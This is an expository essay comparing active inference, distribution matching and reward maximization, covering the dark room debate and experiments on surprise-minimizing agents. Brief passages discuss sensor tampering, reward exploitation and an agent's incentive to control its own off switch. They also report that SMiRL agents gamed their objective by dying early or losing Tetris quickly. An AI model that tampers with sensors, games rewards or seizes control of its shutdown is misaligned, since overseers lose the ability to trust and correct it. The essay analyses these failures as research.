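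Da Costa and colleagues study an agent that plans over a finite number of states up to a fixed final step. It knows the reward of every state and the probability of every transition. Its target is the exponential one, in the limit where β grows without bound. If the agent can see which state it is in, expected free energy has no ambiguity term and equals the KL divergence between predicted and preferred states. They prove that, in this limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent takes the one whose future states have the most entropy.

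The best fixed sequence of actions can be worse than a policy that responds to events. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The red door leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, one with the prize in the left box and the other with the prize in the right box. The agent can tell the rooms apart once it is inside. The blue door leads to a single box that holds the prize 80% of the time. The best policy is to take the red door, see which room it is, and open the correct box, which wins every time. But an agent that compares fixed sequences takes the blue door, because "red door, then left box" and "red door, then right box" each win only half the time.

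The standard active inference scheme compares fixed sequences of actions in this way. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it is Bellman optimal for a planning horizon of one step, but not in general for longer ones. It can still be optimal over longer horizons in some environments, such as those with no randomness, where a fixed sequence can do as well as a plan that adapts along the way.

A recursive scheme removes the limitation. In *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020), the agent scores each action assuming that it will choose well again after seeing what happens. The red door then counts as a certain win. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this scheme coincides with backward induction, so it is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon.

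Both results extend to agents that must infer the state from partial observations, if their inferences are exact. The standard scheme is then optimal for a horizon of one, and the recursive scheme for any finite horizon. Exact inference often takes too much computation, and the published recursive scheme generally approximates it. The reward such an agent gets in practice therefore depends on how good its approximations are.

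Friston and colleagues argue that active inference still has an advantage over reward maximization. In their example, a player has three arms. One side arm wins and the other loses, the player can't switch after picking either, and the middle arm only reveals which side arm wins. They say this game defeats agents that maximize expected payoff, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true of sequences fixed in advance, but a reward maximizer that plans by backward induction would also consult the middle arm first, since doing so leads to a sure win. The advantage in this game therefore comes from this recursive planning. Friston and colleagues also note that their scheme becomes a known form of reinforcement learning in the limit of large β.

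These theorems show that a matcher can imitate a reward maximizer, but only when the target is so sharp that the entropy term just breaks ties. They have little bearing on an agent whose target is meant to be broad. Da Costa and colleagues also compare plans as β grows, not at the limit itself. A target at the limit would give zero probability to everything except the best states, so every plan with any risk of missing those states would have an infinite divergence, and the agent could not tell a small risk from a large one.

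### A preference that no fixed reward can reproduce

Two outcomes are enough to make the case against full equivalence. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its target gives each a probability of one half. Always going left has a divergence from the target of 1 × ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.693 nats. Always going right has the same divergence, and going each way half the time has a divergence of zero.

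No reward for left and right ranks these three behaviours in the same way. If left earns a and right earns b, the even mixture earns (a + b) / 2 on average, which is never more than the larger of a and b. The two pure behaviours are equally good only if a equals b, and then the mixture earns the same as they do.

This is because expected reward is *linear* in the actual distribution, so the expected reward of a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of their expected rewards. The corners of Van Roy's region of reachable distributions come from deterministic policies, and every reward is a linear function on that region, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. A linear function always has a maximum at a corner. KL divergence is curved, so an agent that minimizes it to match a target need not end up at one.

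A defender of equivalence can correctly point out that the matcher still maximizes a number, the negative of the divergence. But that number depends on the whole distribution and can't be divided among outcomes in advance. The nearest thing to a reward for outcome x is ln τ(x) − ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the agent brings about x. This value falls as p(x) rises, so going left becomes less valuable the more often the agent does it.

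Some active inference agents gain nothing by varying their own choices. The schemes that Da Costa and colleagues analyse score each plan separately. In the left-right world, the plans "left" and "right" both score 0.693, where lower is better. Tossing a coin between them also averages 0.693, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin. It would prefer a single plan that led left or right at random, because the environment would then supply the variety. If the agent does go each way half the time, that results from its rule for picking among plans, as in the three-state world.

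The matcher's preference also violates the *independence axiom*, a rule of rational choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem relies on. The axiom implies that someone indifferent between A and B stays indifferent when each is mixed half and half with the same third option. Let A be always going left, and let B and the third option both be always going right. Mixing turns A into a coin toss between left and right and leaves B unchanged. The axiom requires indifference between the coin toss and always going right, but the matcher prefers the coin toss by 0.693 nats. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) makes a similar point about tasks that consist of a set of acceptable policies, which can also violate the axiom.

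Breaking the axiom isn't obviously a fault. A parent with one sweet and two children might reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright. Defenders of the axiom usually answer that the parent cares about fairness, so a full description of the outcome should include how the child came to get the sweet. A defender of equivalence could likewise include the matcher's own probabilities in the outcome. But that would make the claim that every target is a reward on outcomes nearly trivial, since almost any preference over behaviour would qualify.

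People sometimes choose like agents that match a distribution. When one option wins 90% of the time and another wins 10%, they often choose the worse option on about a tenth of their turns. They then win 82% of the time on average, when always choosing the better option would win 90%. Millidge and colleagues point out that minimizing a divergence produces this pattern, and suggest that the extra exploration might be worthwhile in environments that change. Their explanation works only if the person's target distribution over the two options is 0.9 and 0.1, which the objective itself does not require.

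### What rewards can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey through a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture. For instance, a designer might want an agent on a grid to keep moving in one direction, whichever it picks. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the policies that do this better than all the others.

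Another of their examples has two states and two actions, A and B. The designer accepts any policy that uses each action in exactly one state, so AB and BA are both fine and AA and BB are not. If the agent's choices do not affect how often it visits each state, the rewards from the two states simply add up, and

value(AB) + value(BA) = value(AA) + value(BB)

If AB and BA both have the highest possible value, then AA and BB must too, so a reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal.

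A further example is less convincing. It requires a reward that distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the distributions of outcomes they produce. On that view, there is no preference for the reward to express, because both policies produce the same distribution.

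Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

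These results do not apply directly to the 50/50 target, because Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. They mention target distributions as a different notion of task, which they leave for later work. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers random policies. If two policies are optimal under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too, so no such reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Under a reward that treats the three moves alike, the even mixture is optimal, but so is always playing rock.

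Letting the reward depend on history solves some of these problems. A designer could then reward the agent for repeating its previous move, so that it keeps moving in one direction, or for alternating between left and right. But expected reward is also linear in the distribution over histories, so even a history-dependent reward can't make an unpredictable choice strictly better than every predictable one.

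### Reinforcement learning with convex objectives

Some reinforcement learning researchers have dropped the linear objective. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that minimize any convex function of how often they visit states and take actions. A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two inputs is never higher than the same mixture of its values at those inputs. KL divergence from a target distribution is one example, and the paper also covers imitating an expert and exploring as widely as possible.

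Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of solutions. Every fixed reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy, but some convex objectives, such as maximizing entropy, have none.

A changing reward is enough, however. They turn the problem into a game in which one player sets the reward for each round and the other, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, maximizes it. With KL divergence, one version of their method sets the reward for each outcome, up to a constant, at

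ln τ(x) − ln( share of x so far )

Suppose the target is 50/50 and the agent has gone left in three of its first four rounds. The reward for going left is now ln(0.5 / 0.75) = −0.405 and the reward for going right is ln(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.693, so the agent goes right. Each round's policy maximizes that round's reward, and the average of all the policies approaches the target.

So engineers can train a matcher with standard reward-maximizing algorithms. This doesn't make the target a reward, because each round's reward depends on what the agent has already done. Someone who saw only the reward in the fifth round would conclude that the agent's goal was to go right.

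Matching is also not necessarily a harder problem to solve. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that imitating an expert by minimizing KL divergence is a convex problem when the optimizer works with these frequencies, so any solution that is best in its neighbourhood is also best overall.

### Matching in a single run

These results compare distributions, but an agent that lives once produces only one run. This makes little difference for a reward maximizer, since the average reward over possible runs equals the reward of the average run. But it makes a matcher's task ambiguous. The matcher could match its target *across possible runs*, so that each outcome has the right probability at each step, or *over time*, so that each outcome happens with the right frequency within its one run.

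With the 50/50 target and a run of four steps, the two readings favour different behaviour:

| Behaviour | Divergence at the first step, across possible runs | Average divergence of the frequencies within one run |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and go that way four times | 0 | 0.693 |
| Toss a coin before every step | 0 | 0.152 |
| Alternate, starting with left | 0.693 | 0 |

An agent that tosses a coin once and then always goes to the side it picked matches the target across runs, but not within any single run. The alternating agent matches it within a run but not across runs, and it has to remember its last move. Defining the target over whole runs removes the ambiguity about which kind of match counts. If the target makes all 16 possible four-step runs equally likely, only the agent that tosses a coin before every step matches it.

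*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds the same gap in the research literature. Work on convex objectives usually optimizes for the average of infinitely many runs, but in practice the agent gets a finite number, and the solutions to the two problems can differ significantly.

Running the agent for longer removes the mismatch between one run and many only under certain conditions. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that if the agent discounts later steps, the mismatch generally remains even in an endless run. If the agent averages over all steps equally, the mismatch disappears in an endless run, provided that every policy leads the agent to circulate through a single set of states in the long run. The mismatch can remain if the agent might become permanently confined to one part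 of the environment, as when it must pick one of two rooms and can never leave.

The ambiguity matters most for events that happen at most once. Suppose a target gives an irreversible disaster a probability of 0.01. The agent can't match this as a frequency over time, and matching it across possible runs means accepting a 1% chance of disaster. The incentive to take that risk is weak, because an agent that never takes it has a divergence of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But even a weak incentive toward disaster is undesirable, so the designer would do better to give the disaster a probability much closer to zero.

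### Which reward pathologies carry over

Matching a target distribution derived from a misspecified reward doesn't prevent the agent from exploiting the reward, because an error in the reward becomes an error in the target. Suppose an agent can bring about either a good outcome or a bad one, and the designer mistakenly gives the bad one two points more. A reward maximizer always brings about the bad outcome. A matcher does so 88% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 5. The 12% that the matcher gets right at β = 1 is a doubtful benefit, because it would bring about the bad outcome 12% of the time if the designer had correctly given the good outcome the two extra points.

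Sensor tampering also remains a problem when the target describes sensor readings, since ln τ is then a reward for readings. The entropy term does not prevent this, because an agent can fake varied readings as well as constant ones. A controller with a target probability of 0.9 for warm readings could warm its thermometer for nine hours in every ten and leave the room cold throughout.

Only the entropy term, the part of the objective that is not equivalent to a reward function, makes the controller stop at 90% comfort instead of optimizing without limit. This protection weakens as the target gets sharper. A controller that has to reach 99.995% comfort has a reason to install a second heater and probably a third.

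Power-seeking depends on both parts of the objective. Until a matcher reaches its target, it benefits from anything that brings it closer, including control of its own off switch. Entropy can weaken or strengthen this incentive. A matcher that has reached its target and can stay there gains nothing from further control, but one whose target is broader than anything it can yet produce benefits from whatever widens the range of outcomes it can reach.

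## The dark room problem

It seems that an agent whose only aim is to avoid surprising observations could succeed by finding a dark, quiet, empty room and staying there. Critics raise this *dark room problem* against the free energy principle and against *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain's main function is to minimize errors in its predictions. As the three-state world showed, a surprise minimizer goes to its most probable state and stays there. The dispute is over which state is most probable for a living thing, and what determines it.

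### The argument

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, put the argument to supporters of predictive processing. In steps, it runs:

1. An agent's only basic aim is to keep its prediction error low.
2. An agent with that aim goes wherever it will have the least prediction error, and stays.
3. A dark, silent, empty room is such a place, because what the agent senses there hardly changes.
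4. So people and animals should look for rooms like this and stay in them.
5. They don't. Several hours in one would be dreadfully boring, and weeks would be unbearable.
6. So keeping prediction error low is not their only basic aim.

Prediction error plays the same role here as surprisal in the free energy principle, so the argument applies to both theories. Everyone in the debate agrees that people leave dark rooms. Supporters of the theories either deny that the room is unsurprising or say that an agent trying to minimize surprise would look further ahead than the next few hours.

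### Surprise relative to a model

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton opens with a dilemma. How surprising an observation is depends on the probability the agent gives it. If these probabilities are just the frequencies of raw sensory data, the agent should block its senses or head for the nearest dark room. If the agent may interpret its data in any way, the dark room is no longer a problem, but then it seems true by definition that agents reduce surprise.

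Friston answers that critics have confused the entropy of the sensory input s, H(s), with the input's average surprisal under the agent's model m, H(s|m). Entropy measures how much the input varies, so it is low in a dark room. The free energy principle concerns average surprisal, which is low in a dark room only if the agent's model expects darkness.

Suppose an animal can see either darkness or one of eight outdoor views. A surface animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.02 and each outdoor view 0.1225. A cave animal's model gives darkness 0.9 and each outdoor view 0.0125.

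| What the animal looks at | H(s) | H(s\|m), surface animal | H(s\|m), cave animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0 | 3.912 | 0.105 |
| One outdoor view for ever | 0 | 2.100 | 4.382 |
| All eight outdoor views equally | 2.079 | 2.100 | 4.382 |

An animal adapted to life on the surface finds darkness more surprising than anything outdoors, so it leaves the dark room. An animal adapted to caves stays, and Friston points out that such animals exist.

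This reply defeats the argument as stated, since the room is no longer the least surprising place, but it does so by putting the goal into the model. The surface animal leaves because its model gives darkness a probability of 0.02, which has the same effect as a reward for being outdoors. The instruction to minimize surprise gives no reason to choose 0.02 over 0.9. Friston thinks evolution supplies the number, because animals with unsuitable models die out. Clark accepts that the dark room doesn't attract creatures like us, but notes that we then have to explain how we became creatures like us.

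Thornton makes the point with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium. All of them minimize surprise, and all see a blob of pink. One takes its probabilities from the statistics of the image, so it finds the blob unsurprising and does nothing. Another expects every surface to have a texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third, which has a model of football, identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. This is hard to accept in the designer's case, because the robot that did nothing already has very little surprise but would be useless to a designer who wanted good footage of the match.

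The table shows another gap in the reply. Relative surprise gives the surface animal a reason to leave the dark but no reason to look around. Watching one outdoor view forever is exactly as good for it as seeing all eight in turn, and if one view were slightly more probable than the rest, the animal would do best to watch only that one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) makes a related distinction between why animals avoid impoverished surroundings and why they actively explore new ones, although it treats the dark room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

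A distribution matcher does better here because of its entropy term. If its target is the same set of probabilities, its divergence is 2.100 when it stares at one view and 0.020 when it divides its time equally among all eight. The entropy term helps only if the target is broad.

### Predictable hunger

According to Sun and Firestone, the problem also can't be solved by replying that hunger would force the agent to leave, because hunger is one of the more predictable things about a dark room. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who made this point in 2018: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent that cares only about prediction error has no reason to object to a decline it foresees.

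Whether Klein's point succeeds depends on whether the agent has one distribution or two. Suppose the agent forecasts with probability 0.99 that it will be hungry by evening. If that forecast is also the standard for surprise, hunger has a surprisal of 0.010 and the agent may as well stay in the dark room. If the agent has a separate target that gives hunger a probability of 0.01, the same hunger has a surprisal of 4.605, however accurately the agent forecast it, so the agent gets up and eats.

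The hunger objection works against an agent whose only distribution is updated to fit what happens, but not against one with a fixed target. However, an agent whose fixed target gives hunger a low probability has something much like a desire to eat. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, describes the theory's toolkit as having "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", and this economy was part of the theory's appeal.

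### Optimistic predictions and the Homeostatic Room

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) accept that the agent needs expectations that depart from the evidence. They say an animal's model must be biased toward favourable outcomes. The animal may keep expecting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine, and the mismatch with its actual condition drives it to forage. In the dark room, the same expectation becomes more and more wrong until the animal leaves.

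They do not restrict this optimism to the body. People pick up expectations from parents and peers, or by repeating an action until it becomes a habit. Each expectation has a *precision*, the confidence attached to it, which governs how strongly it resists contrary evidence. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation temporarily has higher precision than the expectation of food, so the striker does not eat. (An agent can also remove a mismatch by giving up the expectation, and what prevents this is a separate problem.)

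In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) respond with the Homeostatic Room, a dark room that also has an intravenous drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. An agent that is optimistic only about its bodily condition should find this room ideal, because it meets all of the agent's expectations, but Sun and Firestone doubt that anyone would want to stay.

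The supporter can add friends, walks in the hills and so on to the list of expectations, and then the agent leaves even the Homeostatic Room. Sun and Firestone think this brings desires back into the theory under another name. To be optimistic is to expect what one wants, and people want different things. An optimistic ascetic may expect a day of solitary meditation where someone else expects a feast, and only the ascetic's desires make that prediction optimistic. Sun and Firestone add that evolution can't define what counts as optimistic either, because the ascetic is not following an evolutionary drive toward feasts.

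The charge is serious for a theory meant to replace belief and desire with prediction alone. Van de Cruys and colleagues come close to conceding it when they explain that the theory predicts nothing until someone specifies the organism and its niche and gives the organism expectations about the kinds of state it should occupy. The rest then follows from minimizing long-term prediction error.

Someone who only wants to build an agent can reasonably specify its goal by hand. But the Homeostatic Room shows that a target can omit things, just as a reward can. If a target covers only temperature, glucose and hydration, an agent could meet it by living a good life or by being kept on an intravenous drip.

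### Curiosity

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, defend the theory differently. An agent that must keep its prediction error low over a long period needs to know how the world works, so it should accept some extra error now in order to learn. They express this with expected free energy, which counts information gain in an action's favor. A curious agent would leave the dark room because the room provides no information.

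The argument in Seth and colleagues' letter depends on the claim that the terms that favour exploration "arise naturally" once an agent plans over sequences of future actions. Three of the letter's four authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had argued the opposite a few months earlier in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which the letter cites. If the earlier argument is right, a curious agent would leave the dark room, but its curiosity would be added to the aim of minimizing surprise rather than follow from it.

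It is also not always clear that curiosity solves the problem. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) describes expected free energy as an elegant solution, on the grounds that a human does not expect to spend long in a dark room, although a bat might. This repeats the 2012 reply, which would hold even for an agent with no curiosity.

Even if the agent has an information term, that term shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose an agent can sit in the dark or look out of a window at passing cars, which are red or green in some fixed proportion. It starts by treating every proportion as equally likely. Its target gives darkness a probability of 0.34 and each colour of car 0.33, so it slightly prefers the dark. The agent looks one step ahead and picks the option with the lower expected free energy.

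| Cars seen so far | Information gain from the next car | Expected free energy, window | Expected free energy, dark room |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.916 | 1.079 |
| 10, half of them red | 0.040 | 1.069 | 1.079 |
| 100, half of them red | 0.005 | 1.104 | 1.079 |

The agent goes to the window at once, watches about sixteen cars, and then sits down in the dark for good. A world that keeps changing would give it a reason to get up again, because its knowledge of the traffic would go out of date. A very complicated world would keep it busy for longer. But in any unchanging world that the agent can master, curiosity only delays the point at which it settles in the dark room.

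Sun and Firestone's objections to the curiosity reply concern people. Sun and Firestone ask whether a mind should look ahead a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. Seth and colleagues say only that the horizon is long, which is so loose that almost any behaviour could count as an investment in better predictions. Sun and Firestone also list things people do that teach them next to nothing, such as replaying a favourite song or rereading a poem they love. A terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip has little time left to use any new knowledge.

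The objection about familiar pleasures is stronger than the one about the vague horizon. A modeller can fix the horizon by choosing a number, but no horizon makes a song informative on its hundredth hearing. A supporter can reply that the listener expects to hear the song, but that again puts the goal in the target distribution. Seth and colleagues partly concede the point when they answer "In the details, perhaps not" to the question of whether their approach will explain poetry and rollercoasters.

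Klein argues that systems that work by correcting errors are often slow, and a late answer is no use when a lion is approaching. A small error signal carries little information, so the system needs many rounds of guessing to find out what is going on. If the signal is rich enough to identify the lion straight away, the system might as well have transmitted a description of the lion. Klein allows that the trade-off sometimes favours prediction errors, as in some kinds of motor control. This is an objection to a theory of how brains work, and it does not apply to using long-run surprise only as a standard for judging plans.

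### Confidence that fades with time

Fisher and Hohwy (2024), who work within the free energy tradition, reject the optimism reply in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*. They describe agents as *self-evidencing*, meaning that agents seek out observations that count as evidence for their own models. They agree with the 2012 reply that a dark room suits only an agent whose model specifies dark rooms. But they deny that leaving one has to be optimistic, because an agent can seek evidence for gloomy expectations as well as cheerful ones. An agent that looked for dark rooms would also be acting on an expectation about where it belongs, and seeking out a dull place isn't optimistic.

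Their own explanation starts from the tendency of all ordered things to become disordered. They suggest that a living agent believes its surroundings are growing more volatile, so its confidence in any belief declines over time. The dark room therefore seems increasingly uncertain, and the agent leaves to find somewhere it can confirm its model again. It hopes the next place will be safe for a little longer, and this optimism is a belief that the world still offers such places.

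This answer also applies to the Homeostatic Room, since the agent would come to distrust the drip too. But the agent is in the room and can check. It is reasonable for an agent to lose confidence about places it has not visited lately, but each new observation of the room restores the confidence lost over the last hour. Fisher and Hohwy also say that a good self-evidencing agent keeps track of how volatile its surroundings are. In a room that never changes, such an agent should learn that the room is stable. It would go on distrusting the room only if its belief in growing volatility resisted the evidence, and that belief would be one more thing that somebody, or evolution, had to build in.

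Fisher and Hohwy present the link between optimism and existence as a hypothesis. The evidence they discuss, including their own work with rats, is about how strongly animals respond to good and bad outcomes. It does not test whether animals leave predictable places because they expect those places to get worse.

### Agents trained to minimize surprise

Near the end of the 2012 conversation, Thornton predicted that computer simulations would replace the philosophical debate, and Friston agreed. The best-known simulation of a pure surprise minimizer is SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), which Berseth, Geng and colleagues introduced in *SMiRL* (2019).

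A SMiRL agent has no fixed target. It keeps a running estimate p of how often each state has occurred in the current episode, and its reward for arriving in state s is

r(s) = ln p(s)

so familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones. In the video game Tetris, for example, the agent estimates how often each square of the board has held a block. If a square has been empty in nine frames out of ten, finding it empty again earns ln 0.9 = −0.105 and finding it full earns ln 0.1 = −2.303. The agent adds up these amounts over the whole board. It can raise its reward by returning to familiar states, or by making some state familiar so that it pays more later. The policy therefore also takes the current estimate and the time step as inputs.

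This agent is close to the one in the dark room argument. Its own history determines what counts as surprising, so the 2012 reply, which relies on built-in expectations, does not apply to it.

Berseth and colleagues put such agents in environments with no quiet room. They call an environment *unstable* if unexpected and disruptive events make its states more varied even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In Tetris, for example, blocks keep falling whether or not the player pays attention. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states visited by three agents: SMiRL, a novelty-seeking agent named RND, and an agent that acted at random. They subtracted the random agent's entropy from that of each of the other two and added the differences. A strongly negative total means the environment is disorderly by default and a skilled agent can make it more orderly.

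| Environment | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

DefendTheLine and TakeCover are scenes from the shooting game Doom, in which enemies throw fireballs at the player. The last three rows are Atari games. Berseth and colleagues list totals for six Atari games, of which three are negative and three positive.

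They tested SMiRL on Tetris, the two Doom scenes, and a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its balance on a cliff edge, on a treadmill, and on a pedestal while objects flew at it. For comparison, they trained the novelty seekers RND and ICM and an "oracle" agent that received the task's true reward. They averaged the results over 6 training runs for the games and 12 for the robot.

- **Tetris.** After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played almost perfectly, with no deaths, and matched the oracle. The novelty seekers built ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse as training went on.
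- **Doom.** SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs, because an explosion is an unusual sight. The novelty seekers again got worse.
- **Humanoid.** SMiRL reduced falls in all three settings. At the cliff, it braced against the ground and steadied itself at the edge. The novelty seekers jumped off.

SMiRL could also accept more surprise early on to reduce it later. In a maze named HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. The agent encounters surprise while searching for the doors but little once it is in the room. It learned to reach the room only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places, because SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find it. The need for a bonus supports Millidge's view that exploration has to be added separately.

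The agents learned these skills without any reward for the task, which shows that minimizing surprise does not always lead to idleness. But the outcome depends heavily on the environment. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in static environments SMiRL "may trivially find low entropy policies", which is the dark room problem.

Their appendix reports that the agents found trivial solutions in the unstable games too, until the researchers blocked them. In Doom, agents learned to die as soon as possible because each death returned them to a familiar starting scene, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked their pieces in a single tower, which ended the game with few different boards. The researchers then made the board reset after a loss while the episode continued. The agents' survival in Tetris therefore depends on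 a rule that stops them from limiting the variety of boards by losing early, and Klein's starving thinker had no such rule.

SMiRL also shows how easily an agent can be given a goal through its model. When Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's memory with pictures of a chosen Tetris pattern before play began, it built boards resembling that pattern. Adding eight recorded walks to the humanoid's memory in the same way helped it learn to walk with fewer falls. The rule for computing reward stayed the same, but the added data changed what was familiar to the agent, and so what it tried to bring about.

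### The noisy television

Seeking surprise has the opposite failure. A common way to make an agent explore is to reward it whenever its predictions turn out wrong. If such an agent is in a maze with a television that shows random static, it stops in front of the screen. It can never predict the next frame, so watching always brings more reward, while each corridor of the maze stops giving reward once the agent has learned it. Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, note that several remedies exist but that the problem often persists.

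A distribution matcher has a milder version of this weakness, as its indifference between the random lamp and the cue lamp showed. It seeks only a limited amount of noise, because static beyond what the target specifies increases the divergence. An agent that minimizes expected free energy avoids the television if it already knows that the static is random, because it has nothing to learn from watching it.

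Hugessen and colleagues tried to avoid both failures by letting the agent switch between minimizing and maximizing surprise. At the start of each episode, a simple learning rule picks one of the two aims, and the agent trains on it until the episode ends. The rule then receives a score:

score = | entropy of the agent's states − entropy of a random agent's states | / entropy of a random agent's states

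A random agent isn't controlling anything, so entropy far above or below the random agent's level suggests that an agent has some control. If random behaviour gives an entropy of 100, an agent that lowers it to 80 scores 0.2 and one that raises it to 150 scores 0.5. The rule then favours maximizing entropy, though it still occasionally selects minimizing.

They compared the switching agent with one that always minimized surprise, one that always maximized it, one trained on the true task reward, and a random one, averaging over five training runs:

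| Environment | Always minimizing | Always maximizing | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static maze with a goal | Stands still | Finds the goal | Settles on maximizing and finds the goal |
| Tetris | Survives | Does not solve the game | Settles on minimizing and survives |
| Large field of moving butterflies | Catches them | Avoids them | Settles on minimizing and catches more than half |

The minimizer in the maze is a clear example of a dark room agent. It stays where it is because nothing there moves unless the agent does.

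The switching agent managed all three tasks without seeing their rewards. But its score measures its influence over entropy, so it succeeded only where the task happened to reward order or disorder. When Hugessen and colleagues packed the large field with butterflies, even a random agent caught many of them. The switching agent had the most influence over entropy when it avoided butterflies, so it did, and its task score was low. In a suite of simplified Atari games, it matched the agent trained on the true reward in Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, and came close in Breakout. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, good players and random players produce about the same entropy, so controlling entropy gave the agent little guidance about how to play.

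### Tests from 2026

Later experiments studied the dark room problem with more elaborate agents. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated an active inference agent with full expected free energy, which gave it both a target distribution and a drive to reduce uncertainty. The agent lived on a 25-cell grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and the agent died if it ran out. Food came and went at random, and the agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it had any. The target distribution gave the same probability to every combination of position and energy, except those with no energy, which had a low probability.

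Under this flat target, the agent went to one food source and stayed close by instead of ranging over the grid. It scores each step separately and knows exactly where each move will take it, so the target makes no position better than another, and visiting a new cell for variety does not improve its score. The agent also favours positions with less ambiguity, which leads it to the food. It receives a reading for each source, and a reading taken anywhere other than at that source has a 50% chance of being either value. Away from the food, the two readings contribute 1.386 nats of ambiguity per step. On a source, one reading becomes certain and the total drops to 0.693 nats.

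The agent had in effect found a small Homeostatic Room, with food and clear information in the same spot. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made its choices more random, it roamed more but died sooner. The entropy of its positions was 2.7 nats with fairly random choices and 0.7 with nearly deterministic ones (an even spread over the grid would be 3.2).

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the active inference agent with one that has no target and simply keeps its future actions as varied as possible. This second agent avoids starvation because dying would leave it with no actions to choose from. When the two had similar lifespans, the variety seeker travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent 3.8 times. Moreno-Bote helped to develop the theory behind the variety seeker, and the test environment, a tiny grid with uncertainty only at the food sources,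 favours that theory. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more widely where uncertainty is spread across many places. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a broad target and an information term are enough to keep an agent moving.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, encountered the dark room problem while training language models to do household tasks in a text-based game. The models received 10 points for completing a task. Because they rarely succeeded at first, Wang tried to help them learn by adding a small reward for predicting the next observation more accurately than the one before. This reward could total at most 0.1 per episode.

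Models of three sizes became almost perfectly accurate at predicting what they would see, but used all 50 available steps without completing anything. Success fell to zero after 30 rounds of training for the smallest model, 85 for the middle one and 65 for the largest. The two larger models improved for a while before they collapsed, and none of the later training changes Wang tried restored a collapsed model.

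A reward of 0.1 could outweigh a reward of 10 because the training method, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts all fail and earn prediction rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the results are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They would be the same if every prediction reward were ten times smaller. When the whole group failed, the model learned mainly to be predictable, which led to more failures and so to more groups in which every attempt failed.

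Wang tested this explanation by removing parts of the recipe from the middle-sized model, and then had the final models play 140 games:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, groups where every attempt failed left out | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

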